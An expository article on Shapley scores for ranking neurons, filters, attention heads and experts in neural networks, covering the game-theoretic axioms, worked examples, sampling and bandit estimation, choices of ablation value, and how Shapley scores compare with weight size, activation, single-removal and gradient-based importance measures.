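# Agreement and Disagreement Between Shapley Scores and Other Measures of Neuron Importance

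## What does it mean to say that a neuron is important?

A Shapley score measures how much one part of a trained neural network contributes to the network's performance. It comes from game theory, where it is a rule for dividing a joint profit among the people who earned it. Researchers also rank neurons by the size of their weights, by how strongly they respond to inputs, by how much removing them harms the network, or by the pattern they respond to. These rankings often disagree. Whether a disagreement is an error depends on what each ranking measures, which is not always obvious.

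An artificial neural network is a set of simple calculations, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes the total through a fixed function. The result is the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights until the network's final outputs are useful. In a classifier, each final output stands for one class, and the class with the highest output is the network's answer. A classifier for handwritten digits, for example, has ten classes, 0 to 9. Accuracy is the share of test examples the network classifies correctly.

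Parts of a network other than neurons can also be scored. In networks that process images, the part usually scored is the convolutional filter, a small pattern detector that runs over the whole picture. Language models have attention heads, which carry information between words, and some have experts, blocks of neurons of which only a few run on any given input. "Unit" is a convenient word for all of these, and *Who Does What in Deep Learning* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) uses it this broadly for networks that produce text, images and speech.

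The direct way to learn what a unit does for a network is to switch it off and see what changes. Machine learning researchers call this ablation, and neuroscientists call it a lesion. It means replacing the unit's activation with a value that carries no information about the current input. Later layers learned to work with activations around a typical level, so setting an activation to zero can disrupt them for that reason alone. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) therefore holds a filter's output at its average over a set of images. It does not retrain the network afterwards, because retraining for every combination of filters would take far too much computation. In Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters, switching off the 20 filters with the highest Shapley scores cut accuracy from 74% to 8%, while switching off 20 random filters made no difference. Importance is very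 unevenly spread in that network, so it matters a good deal which filters a ranking puts at the top.

### Coalitions and the Shapley formula

An experimenter can switch off any set of units, not just one at a time. The units left on form a coalition, a term from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide what a group achieves when every possible subgroup could also have achieved something. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, calls the set of all players the grand coalition. For a neural network, that is the intact network.

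A value function v assigns each coalition S a number, v(S), which is the network's performance when only the units in S are on. A unit's importance is therefore always relative to the kind of performance that v measures. *Neuron ranking* (Adamczewski and Park, 2019) uses accuracy on a validation set, a batch of examples kept out of training. Ghorbani and Zou also compute scores for the network's ability to recognise a single class, such as zebras, and for its accuracy on a set of faces balanced by gender and race.

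The marginal contribution of unit i to a coalition S is the change in performance when i joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). This change depends on S. Ghorbani and Zou give the example of two neurons that improve performance when both are on or both are off, and harm it when only one is on. Each neuron's effect depends on the other, so a single score for either neuron has to be based on one coalition or an average over several.

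The Shapley score averages over orderings. Suppose that all units start switched off and come on one by one in a random order, every order being equally likely. Each unit gets credit for the change in performance at the moment it comes on. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defines a player's value as the expected size of that change. Written as a sum over coalitions, with n units in the full set N, the score is

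$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where |S| is the number of units in S and n! is the number of possible orderings. The fraction looks forbidding but has a simple meaning: it is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the units in S come before i. One consequence is easy to miss. Short descriptions of the score often speak of an average over all coalitions, but the coalitions do not count equally. It is the coalition *sizes* that do. In a network of three units, the empty coalition has a weight of one third, each of the two one-unit coalitions has a sixth, and the coalition of both other units has a third. The number of coalitions doubles with every added unit and passes a million at 20, so for real networks researchers estimate the score from a sample of orderings.

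### Why this average and not another

Shapley justified the formula by proving that it is the only one that satisfies a set of axioms for fair division. Modern accounts usually list four axioms.

Efficiency means that the scores of all units add up to the total being divided. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, compare this to three friends splitting a thirty-dollar bill, whose shares must add up to thirty dollars. For a network, the total is v(N) − v(∅), the performance of the intact network minus its performance with every unit off. The subtraction matters because a ten-class classifier with every unit off can still get about one answer in ten right by chance. Adamczewski and Park avoid the subtraction by setting v(∅), the value of the empty coalition, to zero.

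Under symmetry, two units that make the same difference to every coalition get the same score. Under the dummy player condition, a unit that never changes the performance of any coalition, such as a neuron whose weights are all zero, gets a score of zero. Additivity applies when the value function is a sum. If overall performance is performance on one test plus performance on another, a unit's overall score is the sum of its scores on the two tests. Ghorbani and Zou note that several hospitals that cannot share patient data could therefore each compute the scores on their own cases and then combine them by addition.

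Authors label and group the axioms differently. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists three axioms because Shapley's original statement included the dummy player axiom in efficiency. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) uses "additivity" for what nearly everyone else calls efficiency.

The conditions single out the Shapley score only when all of them are required. Dividing the total equally among all units satisfies efficiency, symmetry and additivity, but it gives credit to dead neurons. Giving each unit its marginal contribution in one fixed ordering satisfies everything except symmetry, because whichever of two identical units comes first gets the credit. Both rules satisfy efficiency, so Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues go too far when they describe it as unique to the Shapley value among such rules.

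The single-removal score, which is the performance lost when one unit is turned off and all the others stay on, meets symmetry, additivity and the dummy condition but fails efficiency. *Shapley values* (2019) illustrates this failure with an example about charitable giving. Alice and Bob each give $1,000 to a project that produces 15 units of benefit, and the project produces nothing if either gift is missing. Removing either gift therefore loses all 15 units, so Alice and Bob are credited with 15 each, a total of 30 units of credit for 15 units of benefit. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each.

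Efficiency holds for neural networks even though switching on an extra filter sometimes lowers accuracy. Along any one ordering, each step starts from the performance at which the last step ended, so the steps add up to v(N) − v(∅) whether they go up or down, and the average over orderings has the same total. Adamczewski and Park's worry that efficiency may break down in this case is therefore unnecessary. Some units do get negative scores, and these can be useful. In a network that classifies faces by gender, Ghorbani and Zou switched off the filters with the most negative scores for accuracy on the balanced set of faces, and accuracy on the faces of Black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%.

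Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953, and *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) describes its wide use since then in economics and political science. *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) applied it to neural networks as multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis. Most lesion studies then removed one element at a time, whereas this method used many combinations of lesions. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) derives the same formula from the same axioms to rank neurons in networks that learn one task after another.

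### A game with three neurons

For example, suppose a network has three neurons, a, b and c, and we measure its performance in points of accuracy above the level with all three off. Neurons a and b are duplicates, so turning on either one adds 40 points, and turning on both still adds only 40. Neuron c adds 20 points whether or not the others are on. The intact network therefore scores 60.

Three neurons can come on in six orders. Each row of the table gives the marginal contribution of each neuron in one of them.

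| Order | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| a, c, b | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| b, a, c | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| b, c, a | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| c, a, b | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| c, b, a | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| Average | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Whichever duplicate is turned on first adds 40 points, and the other adds none. Each is first in half of the orders, so each averages 20. Neuron c adds 20 in every order. The three scores are equal, and they add up to 60, as the efficiency property requires.

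The axioms give the same answer without a table. The game splits into a part worth 40 points that involves only a and b, and a part worth 20 that involves only c. In the 40-point part, c is a dummy and gets nothing, while a and b are interchangeable and get 20 each. In the 20-point part, a and b are dummies and c gets all 20. By additivity, each neuron's score in the full game is the sum of its scores in the two parts, which is 20 for all three.

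Still, it is a little odd that a and c tie. Neuron a's 20 is half the credit for a 40-point job that b could do alone, while c's 20 is for work that no other neuron does. An engineer who had to delete one of the two would care which one, and other measures do rank the three neurons differently.

### Loss, share and representation

"How important is this neuron?" can be at least three different questions: what the network loses without the neuron, what share of the result should be credited to it, or what it represents.

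Lesion studies traditionally examine the damage caused by removing a part, and the single-removal score measures this directly. If removing a unit from the intact network does serious damage, the unit was necessary. The score is therefore the right one to check before deleting a single neuron, but it is a poor guide to the effect of removing several at once.

The Shapley score gives each neuron a share of the network's performance. Serrano calls it a normative answer to the question of who should get what, in which players who contribute more to the groups they belong to should receive more. The shares add up to the network's total performance, so one can read each as a fraction of that total. Fakhar and Hilgetag worked with a network of 19 neurons that played the arcade game Space Invaders and scored 337 points on average, so a neuron with a Shapley score of 80 would account for a little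 under a quarter of that average. Removing the neuron would not necessarily lower the average by 80 points, however. In the three-neuron game, for example, removing neuron a does not lower performance at all.

In the same Space Invaders network, loss and share differed widely for one neuron. When Fakhar and Hilgetag silenced the neurons one at a time, the neuron they label 0 made almost no difference. When they computed Shapley scores from many combinations of lesions, neuron 0 was the most influential of all. They conclude that single lesions gave biased results. That seems fair if the aim is to describe what a neuron contributes across many states of the network, which was their aim. But the single lesion accurately measured what the intact network loses when only neuron 0 is silenced.

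A unit's content is what it represents, meaning the inputs, or features of inputs, that go with high activation. The interestingness indexes of data mining measure content, since they rate the pattern a unit stands for, for instance by how many objects it covers. A unit can represent little and still contribute a lot to the output, or the reverse. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues trained a small network to predict a chaotic series of numbers and found a neuron whose activity barely changed but which contributed a lot to the output, because later steps in the network transformed its weak signal. They also cite work on macaque monkeys in which researchers could read task information from brain regions that played no causal part in the task.

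A high Shapley score also doesn't show what a unit computes, as Fakhar and Hilgetag note. Ghorbani and Zou first found the filters that mattered most for particular classes, then looked at the images that activated each one most strongly to learn what it detected. An important filter for the zebra class responded to diagonal stripes. One for the dumbbell class responded to people with bare arms, probably because photographs of dumbbells so often include them.

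So two sound scores can differ because they measure different things, and sometimes we can predict when they will. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) does this for the input variables of statistical models that estimate how a medical or social treatment affects different people. Testing a variable alone, which corresponds to a unit's solo score, gives a score near zero if the variable is predictive only in combination with others. A variable that closely tracks many others scores near zero when it is removed, and its Shapley score is also near zero because the credit is divided among the whole group.

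The Shapley score can be zero even when the solo score and the single-removal score are not. Suppose that in a network of three units, one unit adds 10 points on its own, adds 10 when it joins both of the others, and subtracts 20 when it joins either one alone. With the weights given earlier, the gains and losses cancel, so its Shapley score is zero, while its solo score and single-removal score are both 10. All three numbers are correct. But if two researchers reported different Shapley scores for the same unit, using the same value function and the same way of switching units off, at least one of them would have made an error.

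## How are Shapley scores for neurons computed, and which choices change them?

Nearly every published Shapley score for a neuron is an estimate, because an exact score depends on all $2^n$ coalitions of a network's n units. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) scores whole layers of the language model LLaMA-7B, and its 32 layers form about 4.3 billion coalitions. For the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, the number of coalitions has more than 5,000 digits.

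Shapley scores can be computed exactly for very small groups of neurons, since a group of nine has only 512 subsets. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) picks out groups of neurons that together produce one behaviour, such as adding the plural -s, and, for several of these groups, tests every subset of the neurons. Measurements like these would be enough to compute exact scores within each group.

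### Sampling orderings

Shapley scores can be estimated from a random sample of orderings instead of all of them. Each ordering of n units takes about n measurements and gives one marginal contribution for every unit. A unit's estimated score is the average of its contributions over the sample. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it doesn't tend to be too high or too low. The contributions within each ordering add up to the correct total (the efficiency property), so the estimates do too, even if every one of them is wrong. A correct total is therefore not evidence that the sample was large enough.

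The typical error of an estimate is σ/√m, where m is the number of orderings and σ is the standard deviation of the neuron's marginal contribution across orderings. Neurons that overlap with others have a large σ. In the three-neuron game, neuron c's estimate is exact after one ordering, because c always adds 20 points. Neuron a, one of the two duplicates, adds 40 points in half of the orderings and nothing in the rest, so its σ is 20. Its typical error is about 9 points after five orderings and 2 points after a hundred. With five orderings, more than a third of experiments would give one duplicate 32 points or more and the other 8 or fewer.

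Samples this small do occur in practice. Adamczewski, Li and van Gool (2024), in *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression*, used 5 to 10 orderings per layer to decide which filters to delete from image classifiers. They also tried a regression method, which looks for the scores whose sums best predict the performance of sampled coalitions:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{S} k(S)\Bigl[v(S)-\sum_{j\in S}\phi_j\Bigr]^2,\qquad k(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

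The weight k(S) makes the solution equal the Shapley scores when the sum runs over all coalitions. Very small and very large coalitions get the most weight. In a layer of ten units, a coalition of one or nine counts 70 times as much as a coalition of five. An experimenter can stop after any number of coalitions, which is an advantage over using orderings because even one ordering of a wide layer takes many measurements.

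In a layer of ten filters, small enough to compute exact Shapley scores, Adamczewski and colleagues measured how much each ranking overlapped with the best possible sets of filters to keep. Exact scores reached 0.688 on this overlap measure, compared with 0.676 for estimates from sampled orderings and 0.678 for estimates from regression. The estimates therefore did nearly as well as exact scores in this small layer, but larger layers had no exact scores for comparison.

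### The Neuron Shapley algorithm

To score every filter in Inception-v3, Ghorbani and Zou had to reduce the computation in two more ways. Their algorithm, Neuron Shapley, starts each ordering from the intact network and switches filters off in random order, which is equivalent to switching them on in the reverse order. A filter's marginal contribution is the drop in performance when the algorithm switches it off.

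The first way to reduce computation is truncation, in which the algorithm stops measuring an ordering once performance falls below a threshold and records a contribution of zero for each remaining filter. When filters are turned off one by one in random order, Inception-v3 stops working after about 10% of them are off, and SqueezeNet, the smaller network that classifies faces by gender, after about 20%. Most orderings of Inception-v3's filters ended before 1,500 were off, so truncation avoided more than nine-tenths of the measurements.

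The assumption behind truncation is reasonable, since a single filter can do little for a network that no longer works. But no filter is credited with the performance that remains at the threshold. The paper gives the threshold for Inception-v3 as 20% accuracy in one appendix and 10% in another. At 20%, the scores could add up to almost 20 points less than efficiency requires.

The Shapley formula gives every coalition size the same weight, but because this network collapses early, nearly all the credit comes from the largest coalitions. A given filter is among the first tenth to be switched off in only one ordering in ten. In the other nine it gets roughly zero credit, with or without truncation. Its Shapley score is therefore about a tenth of its average effect in a network that is still at least 90% intact.

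The second reduction in computation comes from a multi-armed bandit algorithm. Ghorbani and Zou wanted to identify the 100 most important filters, so precise scores for the other 17,000 were of little use to them. For each filter, the algorithm keeps a running average and a confidence interval around it. It continues sampling a filter only while the interval contains the 100th-highest current score, because otherwise the filter's place inside or outside the top 100 is already settled.

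The interval comes from a standard bound. After $t_i$ samples of filter i, with average $\hat\phi_i$ and variance $\hat\sigma_i^2$, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$|\phi_i-\hat\phi_i|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2\,\hat\sigma_i^2\ln(2/\delta)}{t_i}}\;+\;\frac{7R}{3}\,\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{t_i-1}$$

R is the range of possible contributions, which Ghorbani and Zou set to 1. On SqueezeNet, the bandit rule needed 8.7% as many samples as plain sampling, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.988, where 1 would mean an identical order. The full calculation for Inception-v3 took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each.

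The guarantee is much weaker for ordinary filters. Dividing Inception-v3's 74% accuracy equally among its filters gives each about 0.00004. The algorithm ignores differences smaller than 0.0001, and after the 3,000 orderings used for Inception-v3, the last term of the bound alone is about 0.002. The bound is therefore informative only for filters with unusually high scores. Ghorbani and Zou call it pessimistic, and the close match on SqueezeNet supports them, but there is little reason to trust the order of the thousands of filters in the middle of the Inception-v3 ranking.

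*Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* uses sampling, truncation and the bandit rule together on ResNet-18, another image classifier. Learning ten tasks in sequence took 62 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 50 minutes for the most accurate competing method that also stored no data from earlier tasks. The computation needed for estimation is still the method's main practical limitation, since it grows with the width of the network.

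### Multiperturbation Shapley-value Analysis

The software package of Dixit and colleagues samples orderings without truncation or a bandit rule. It silences a neuron or filter by setting its activation to zero, and an expert by leaving its output out of the calculation. Its main addition to the older lesion method is that v(S) can be a whole image, or any other list of outputs, instead of a single number. The package then computes a separate Shapley score for each element, and Dixit and colleagues call the resulting array a Shapley mode.

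They tried this on a face-generating network with 1,987 filters. For each coalition the network generated the same 32 faces, and each filter's Shapley mode has one number for every colour value of every pixel in those faces. One set of coalitions serves all the pixels because the contributions are averaged element by element. At each pixel, the contributions of all filters add up to the difference between the intact network's picture and the picture with every filter off. The three filters in the last layer produced red, green and blue. A positive contribution makes a pixel brighter, which may or may not make the face more convincing, so these numbers do not measure performance.

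Their largest test was Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with eight experts in each of 32 layers, or 256 in all. They sampled 1,000 of the 256! possible orderings and stored the model's weights at 4-bit precision to save time. The run took just under nine days on one A100 graphics processor, or roughly three seconds for each of about 256,000 coalitions.

Because the scores took that much computation, the tests had to be short. The model did 30 additions, 30 subtractions and 30 multiplications, and identified the language of 15 sentences in each of five languages. A single sentence therefore changes the accuracy for its language by almost 7 percentage points. Sampling more orderings would not remove the error from using so few sentences, because every coalition is tested on the same 15. Ghorbani and Zou drew a new batch of 128 images for each ordering, so the error from the choice of images averages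 out across orderings.

### What counts as performance

Even an exact score depends on the value function. Ghorbani and Zou scored the filters of Inception-v3 a second time, using a value function that subtracted the network's accuracy on unaltered images from an attacker's success in fooling it with tiny changes to images. The rank correlation between these scores and the ordinary accuracy scores was 0.3, so a filter's place in one ranking only weakly predicts its place in the other.

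Two measures of the same ability can also disagree. A network gives each possible answer a raw number, called a logit, and picks the answer with the highest one. Researchers can measure its performance by accuracy or by the margin between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that switching off some neurons increased this margin on average but lowered accuracy. It suggests this happens because switching them off greatly favours the right answer on some prompts but not on others.

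For example, suppose that, in a given coalition, the right answer's margin is 1 on each of three prompts when a neuron is on, and 8, −1 and −1 when it is off. Switching the neuron on raises accuracy from one in three to three in three but lowers the average margin from 2 to 1. Its marginal contribution to that coalition is therefore positive if measured by accuracy and negative if measured by average margin.

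A value function can also compare the outputs with the correct answers or with the intact network's outputs. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), Li and Janson imagine a model that finds a nearly optimal answer and then adds noise, which changes its predictions without making them better or worse on average. The part that adds the noise doesn't help the model get answers right, but it is needed to reproduce the model's behaviour. Li and Janson prefer to compare with the intact model, partly because it gives a probability for every possible answer. This provides much more information than a single correct answer, so the comparison needs fewer examples.

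### What replaces a silenced unit

Zero ablation replaces a silenced unit's activation with zero, and mean ablation replaces it with its average. Resample ablation uses the unit's activation on another, randomly chosen input. Counterfactual ablation uses its activation on a matched input that differs only in the detail under study, such as the same sentence with different names. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is not inherently a neutral value for the model.

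A network of two neurons can show the difference. Neuron p has an activation of 9 or 11, neuron q has an activation of 0 or 4, and all four combinations are equally common. The network outputs the sum of the two activations. Performance is how close the output is to the intact network's output, so each entry in the table is an average squared error.

| Neurons on | Error with zero ablation | Error with mean ablation |
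|---|---|---|
| p and q | 0 | 0 |
| p only | 8 | 4 |
| q only | 101 | 1 |
| neither | 149 | 5 |

A neuron's marginal contribution is the amount by which turning it on reduces the error. With zero ablation, neuron p reduces the error by 149 − 8 = 141 if it is turned on first and by 101 if it is turned on second, so its Shapley score is the average, 121. Neuron q scores 28. With mean ablation, p scores 1 and q scores 4, so q ranks above p.

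Zero ablation gives p credit for a steady 10 units of output that a constant could supply. Mean ablation gives credit only for variation, and q varies more. Zero-ablation scores show what happens if an engineer deletes a neuron without replacing its output. Mean ablation is better here for finding which neuron carries more information about the input. Resample ablation would double every error in the last column and leave q ahead of p, 8 to 2.

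Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of harm from replacing a unit's activation. The replacement deletes the information that the unit carried, and it can also "spoof" the later layers by giving them false information. Only the harm from deletion reflects the unit's importance. Suppose a model relies on a single unit to tell two inputs apart. If the model lost that unit's information, it should give each answer a probability of one half. If the unit instead receives its activation from the other input, the model is certain of the wrong answer.

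Their remedy, optimal ablation, replaces the activation with the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}\,L\bigl(M_A(X,a),\,M(X)\bigr)$$

Here M(X) is the intact model's output for input X, $M_A(X,a)$ is its output when unit A has the fixed activation a, and L measures the distance between the two. No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average than the best constant, because the damage from a random replacement is an average over constants, and an average cannot be lower than its lowest member. In the two-neuron network, the best constant for each neuron is its mean. In a real network, later layers respond nonlinearly, so the mean can be a poor replacement. For example, a neuron whose activation is 0 or 10 equally often has a mean of 5, a value the later layers may never have received.

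Li and Janson tested the 156 attention heads and processing blocks of GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences in which it has to work out which of two people receives something. For the median component, the damage under optimal ablation was 11% of the damage under zero ablation, 18% of that under resample ablation and 33% of that under mean ablation. So for a typical component, most of the damage measured under zero ablation came from the zero itself. The methods differed less in how they ranked the components than in how much damage they measured. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

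These are single-removal results, but every marginal contribution in a Shapley score depends on the same choice. Other single-removal and group tests suggest which findings survive a change of method:

- In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the same part of GPT-2 small, its first processing block, came top for recalling facts under zero ablation, mean ablation and swaps between inputs, though the sizes of the effects changed.
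- *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that silencing the neurons tied to one kind of task hurt that kind of task most under zero, mean and counterfactual ablation alike.
- *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) used single removals to look for backup attention heads, which take over when another head fails. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ranking scored 0.60 with zero ablation and 0.75 with mean ablation.

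Very large effects and broad patterns therefore seem fairly robust to the choice of replacement value, while finer distinctions depend on it. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) used zero ablation because it found that mean ablation gave more variable results in models that grade other models' answers. Lower variability is a practical advantage, but it does not rule out a consistent error.

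Li and Janson note that Shapley averaging works with any kind of ablation. Using optimal ablation would take a lot of computation, because the best constant for one unit depends on which others are off. When they searched for small working subnetworks, they could not recompute the constants for every candidate. The 256,000 coalitions in the Mixtral experiment would have the same problem. One could fix a constant for each unit in advance, but it would be optimal only when no other unit is off.

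### Coalitions the network never met in training

Networks are normally trained with every unit on, so they aren't trained to work with half their units off. Shapley sampling mostly tests them in such states. Inception-v3 collapses early in a random ordering and no longer works for the remaining nine-tenths or so.

The replacement value affects how much of a network can be ablated before it stops working. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) ablated between 71% and 95% of the connections in several language models. With zero ablation, accuracy fell below 0.4% in every model with at least 410 million parameters. With mean ablation, accuracy across the models ranged from 14% to 68%. A less disruptive replacement therefore changes the size of each contribution and also keeps smaller coalitions working, so that they too can contribute to the score. Two Shapley scores for the same neuron, computed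 with different replacement values, may in effect average over different ranges of coalition sizes, even though the formula is the same.

Li and Janson observe that one can usually work out a neuron's activation almost exactly from the others in its layer, so nearly any intervention creates a combination of activations that never occurred in training. This does no harm if the later layers process the new value just as they would have processed the old one. A familiar activation can also mislead when it belongs to a different input.

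Dropout switches off random units throughout training, so using it would make coalitions resemble the conditions the network was trained under. But it also changes the network under study. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second SqueezeNet with dropout. It could lose almost half of its filters without harm, and its Shapley scores were closer to zero. Li and Janson expect dropout to spread each function over many units, which would make zero ablation more accurate but the network harder to interpret.

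For models with experts, one can restrict the coalitions to those that arise in normal use. *SHAPE* (2026) uses the groups of experts that the model's router, the part that assigns work to experts, selects together. An expert scores highly if it often appears in these groups and the others seldom appear together without it. This avoids unfamiliar coalitions and requires no extra test runs. However, the score is based on how often a group occurs rather than how well the model performs with it, and *SHAPE* presents it only as a Shapley-style approximation.

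### One layer or the whole network

The score also depends on which units are included in the game. Adamczewski and colleagues score one layer at a time and leave the others intact. In their example, a network's accuracy drops from 90% to 10% when a whole layer of three nodes is turned off. Node 1 contributes 45, 45, 15, 35, 5 and 5 percentage points in the six orderings, an average of 25. Node 2 also scores 25. The paper lists node 3's score as 30.3, but it should be 30 because the three scores must add up to the total drop of 80 points.

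Ghorbani and Zou object that scoring a single layer misses interactions between layers. Scoring each layer separately can also inflate the total. Suppose a network has one neuron in each of two layers and gains 60 points only when both are on. Each neuron scores 30 in a single game for the whole network, but 60 if each layer has its own game, because the other layer's neuron is then always on. Scores computed separately for each layer are therefore not shares of one total, and ranking them in a single list can mislead.

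Merging units also changes the scores. If three neurons are all necessary for 60 points, each scores 20. If two of them count as one unit, the pair scores 30 instead of the 40 they total separately. An expert's score therefore can't substitute for the scores of the neurons inside it.

### Faster and more stable estimates

Some recent methods save time by leaving out part of the formula. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) scores an attention head by its separate effect plus half of its interaction with each other head, and ignores interactions among three or more. The shortened formula gives the exact Shapley score for two duplicates, but not for three. If three duplicate neurons are worth 40 points together, each has a separate effect of 40 and an interaction of −40 with each of the others, so the formula gives each a score of zero instead of the true 13.3.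 The method also uses the entropy of the heads' attention patterns, a measure of their variety, whereas most neuron studies use performance.

Other methods estimate the full Shapley score and try to get more accuracy from each measurement. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) trains a simple model, such as a set of decision trees, to predict v(S) from the list of units that are on. It computes the simple model's Shapley scores, then corrects them using the sampled coalitions. If the simple model predicts well, the correction is small and the estimate has lower variance. The estimate stays unbiased as long as the coalitions used for the correction were not used to train the simple model.

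*SIM-Shapley* (2025) works in rounds and blends each new estimate with the running one, which reduces noise. Its stopping rule compares the largest standard error of any score with the spread between the scores. Such a rule would be useful for neurons, where researchers often choose a round number of orderings in advance.

So far, published tests of such methods mostly involve far fewer players than a neural network has neurons. *ShapleyOG* (2026), which models the value function with a Gaussian process, reports its errors after 4,096 and 8,192 evaluations on problems with 13 to 111 input features. The larger budget equals half the number of possible coalitions of 14 features, but it would not complete half of one ordering of 17,216 filters.

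## What do the other importance and interestingness scores measure?

Most other scores take far less computation than a Shapley score. Some need only the network's weights or one run per test example, and the interestingness indexes from data mining can be computed without running a network. These scores take less computation because they leave something out, such as the effect of other units or the correct answers.

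In the three-neuron game, the duplicates a and b and the independent neuron c all have a Shapley score of 20, but they differ on several other scores.

### Weight size and mean activation

The simplest score adds up the sizes of a unit's weights. If unit i applies the weight $w_{ij}$ to its j-th input, then

$$\text{weight size}_i=\sum_j |w_{ij}|$$

The size of a neuron's incoming weights shows how strongly it can respond to its inputs, and measuring it requires no data. But networks with different weights can produce exactly the same outputs. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In such a network, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving the weights that later neurons apply to it changes no outputs. This doubles the neuron's weight size without changing its Shapley score.

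Mean activation measures how active a unit is on typical data. With $a_i(x)$ as the activation of unit i on input x, and M inputs in all,

$$\text{mean activation}_i=\frac{1}{M}\sum_x |a_i(x)|$$

A neuron can rank first by this measure even if all its outgoing weights are zero, because the formula leaves out everything that happens after the activation. The formula also counts a steady activation in full, so in the two-neuron example it ranks p, with a mean of 10, above q, with a mean of 2. Shapley scores under zero ablation give the same order.

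### Removing or adding one unit

The single-removal score and the solo score are each a single marginal contribution:

$$\text{single removal}_i=v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\}),\qquad \text{solo}_i=v(\{i\})-v(\varnothing)$$

In the three-neuron game, the single-removal scores of a, b and c are 0, 0 and 20, and their solo scores are 40, 40 and 20. Single removal misses units that have a substitute, while the solo score misses units that work only in combination with others. Both scores also appear in the Shapley formula, but each has a weight of only 1/n, which is 1/17,216 for a filter in Inception-v3.

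In language models, researchers usually do single removals by activation patching, which copies one unit's activation from a run on one input into a run on a matched input, as in counterfactual ablation. Each unit needs a separate run, so a full set of single removals in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, takes about 459,000 runs per prompt.

### Gradients as a shortcut

A gradient is a slope. If m is some measure of the network's output, the gradient of m with respect to a unit's activation is the rate at which m changes when the activation changes by a tiny amount. One calculation, the backward pass, gives the gradients for all units at once. Attribution patching uses them to predict what activation patching would find:

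$$g_i=(a_i-a_i')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}$$

Here $a_i'$ is the activation that would replace $a_i$, and $g_i$ is how much $m$ would fall after the replacement if $m$ were linear in $a_i$. If the replacement is zero, the formula becomes gradient times activation.

A gradient score needs a measure m that varies smoothly, which rules out accuracy. A tiny change in one activation almost never changes which class the model predicts, so the gradient of accuracy is zero nearly everywhere. Researchers instead use the difference between two logits or the log probability of the correct answer. A gradient score and a Shapley score for accuracy therefore use different measures of performance, and could disagree for that reason alone.

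### How a needed unit can score near zero

Saturation is one way the straight-line assumption fails. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example in which the output rises steeply and then levels off, with numbers that fit $f(x)=1-e^{-5x}$. If x is a unit's activation and equals 1, removing the unit by setting x to 0 would lower the output by 0.993. Gradient times activation predicts a drop of only 0.034, because the curve is almost flat at x = 1, with a slope of 0.034.

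An attention head divides its attention among the words of the input, in shares that add up to one. Heads often saturate, which means that nearly all of the attention is on one word and small changes to the head's inputs barely alter the shares. A large change could still move the attention to another word.

Gradient-based scores can make a different error when a unit's effects on the output cancel. Suppose a unit with activation a = 1 adds 4a to the output directly and subtracts 2a² through a later layer. At a = 1 the slopes of these effects are 4 and −4, so the gradient is zero. But removing the unit would take away 4 points and give back only 2, a loss of 2 points. A score of zero would be right if both effects were linear with these slopes. Because the second effect is curved, its slope implies that it subtracts 4 points instead of 2, which is enough to cancel the first effect completely.

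Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified both problems in attribution patching and proposed a modified method, AtP\*. To handle saturated attention, AtP\* recalculates the attention shares with the replacement activation instead of using their slope. To handle cancelling paths, it runs the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. In the example, blocking the later layer leaves a slope of 4, so the unit no longer scores zero.

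### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by averaging the slope over the whole range between the replacement activation and the actual one. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, apply it to single neurons in this form:

$$\text{IG}_i=(a_i-a_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}\Big|_{a_i'+\alpha(a_i-a_i')}\,d\alpha$$

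By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the exact integral equals the change in m when $a_i'$ replaces $a_i$ and nothing else changes. This is the single-removal effect, so duplicates still score zero. In practice, researchers approximate the integral by adding up a limited number of slopes. With the ten-point sum that Arora, Wu and colleagues use, the saturation example scores 0.77 instead of the exact 0.993.

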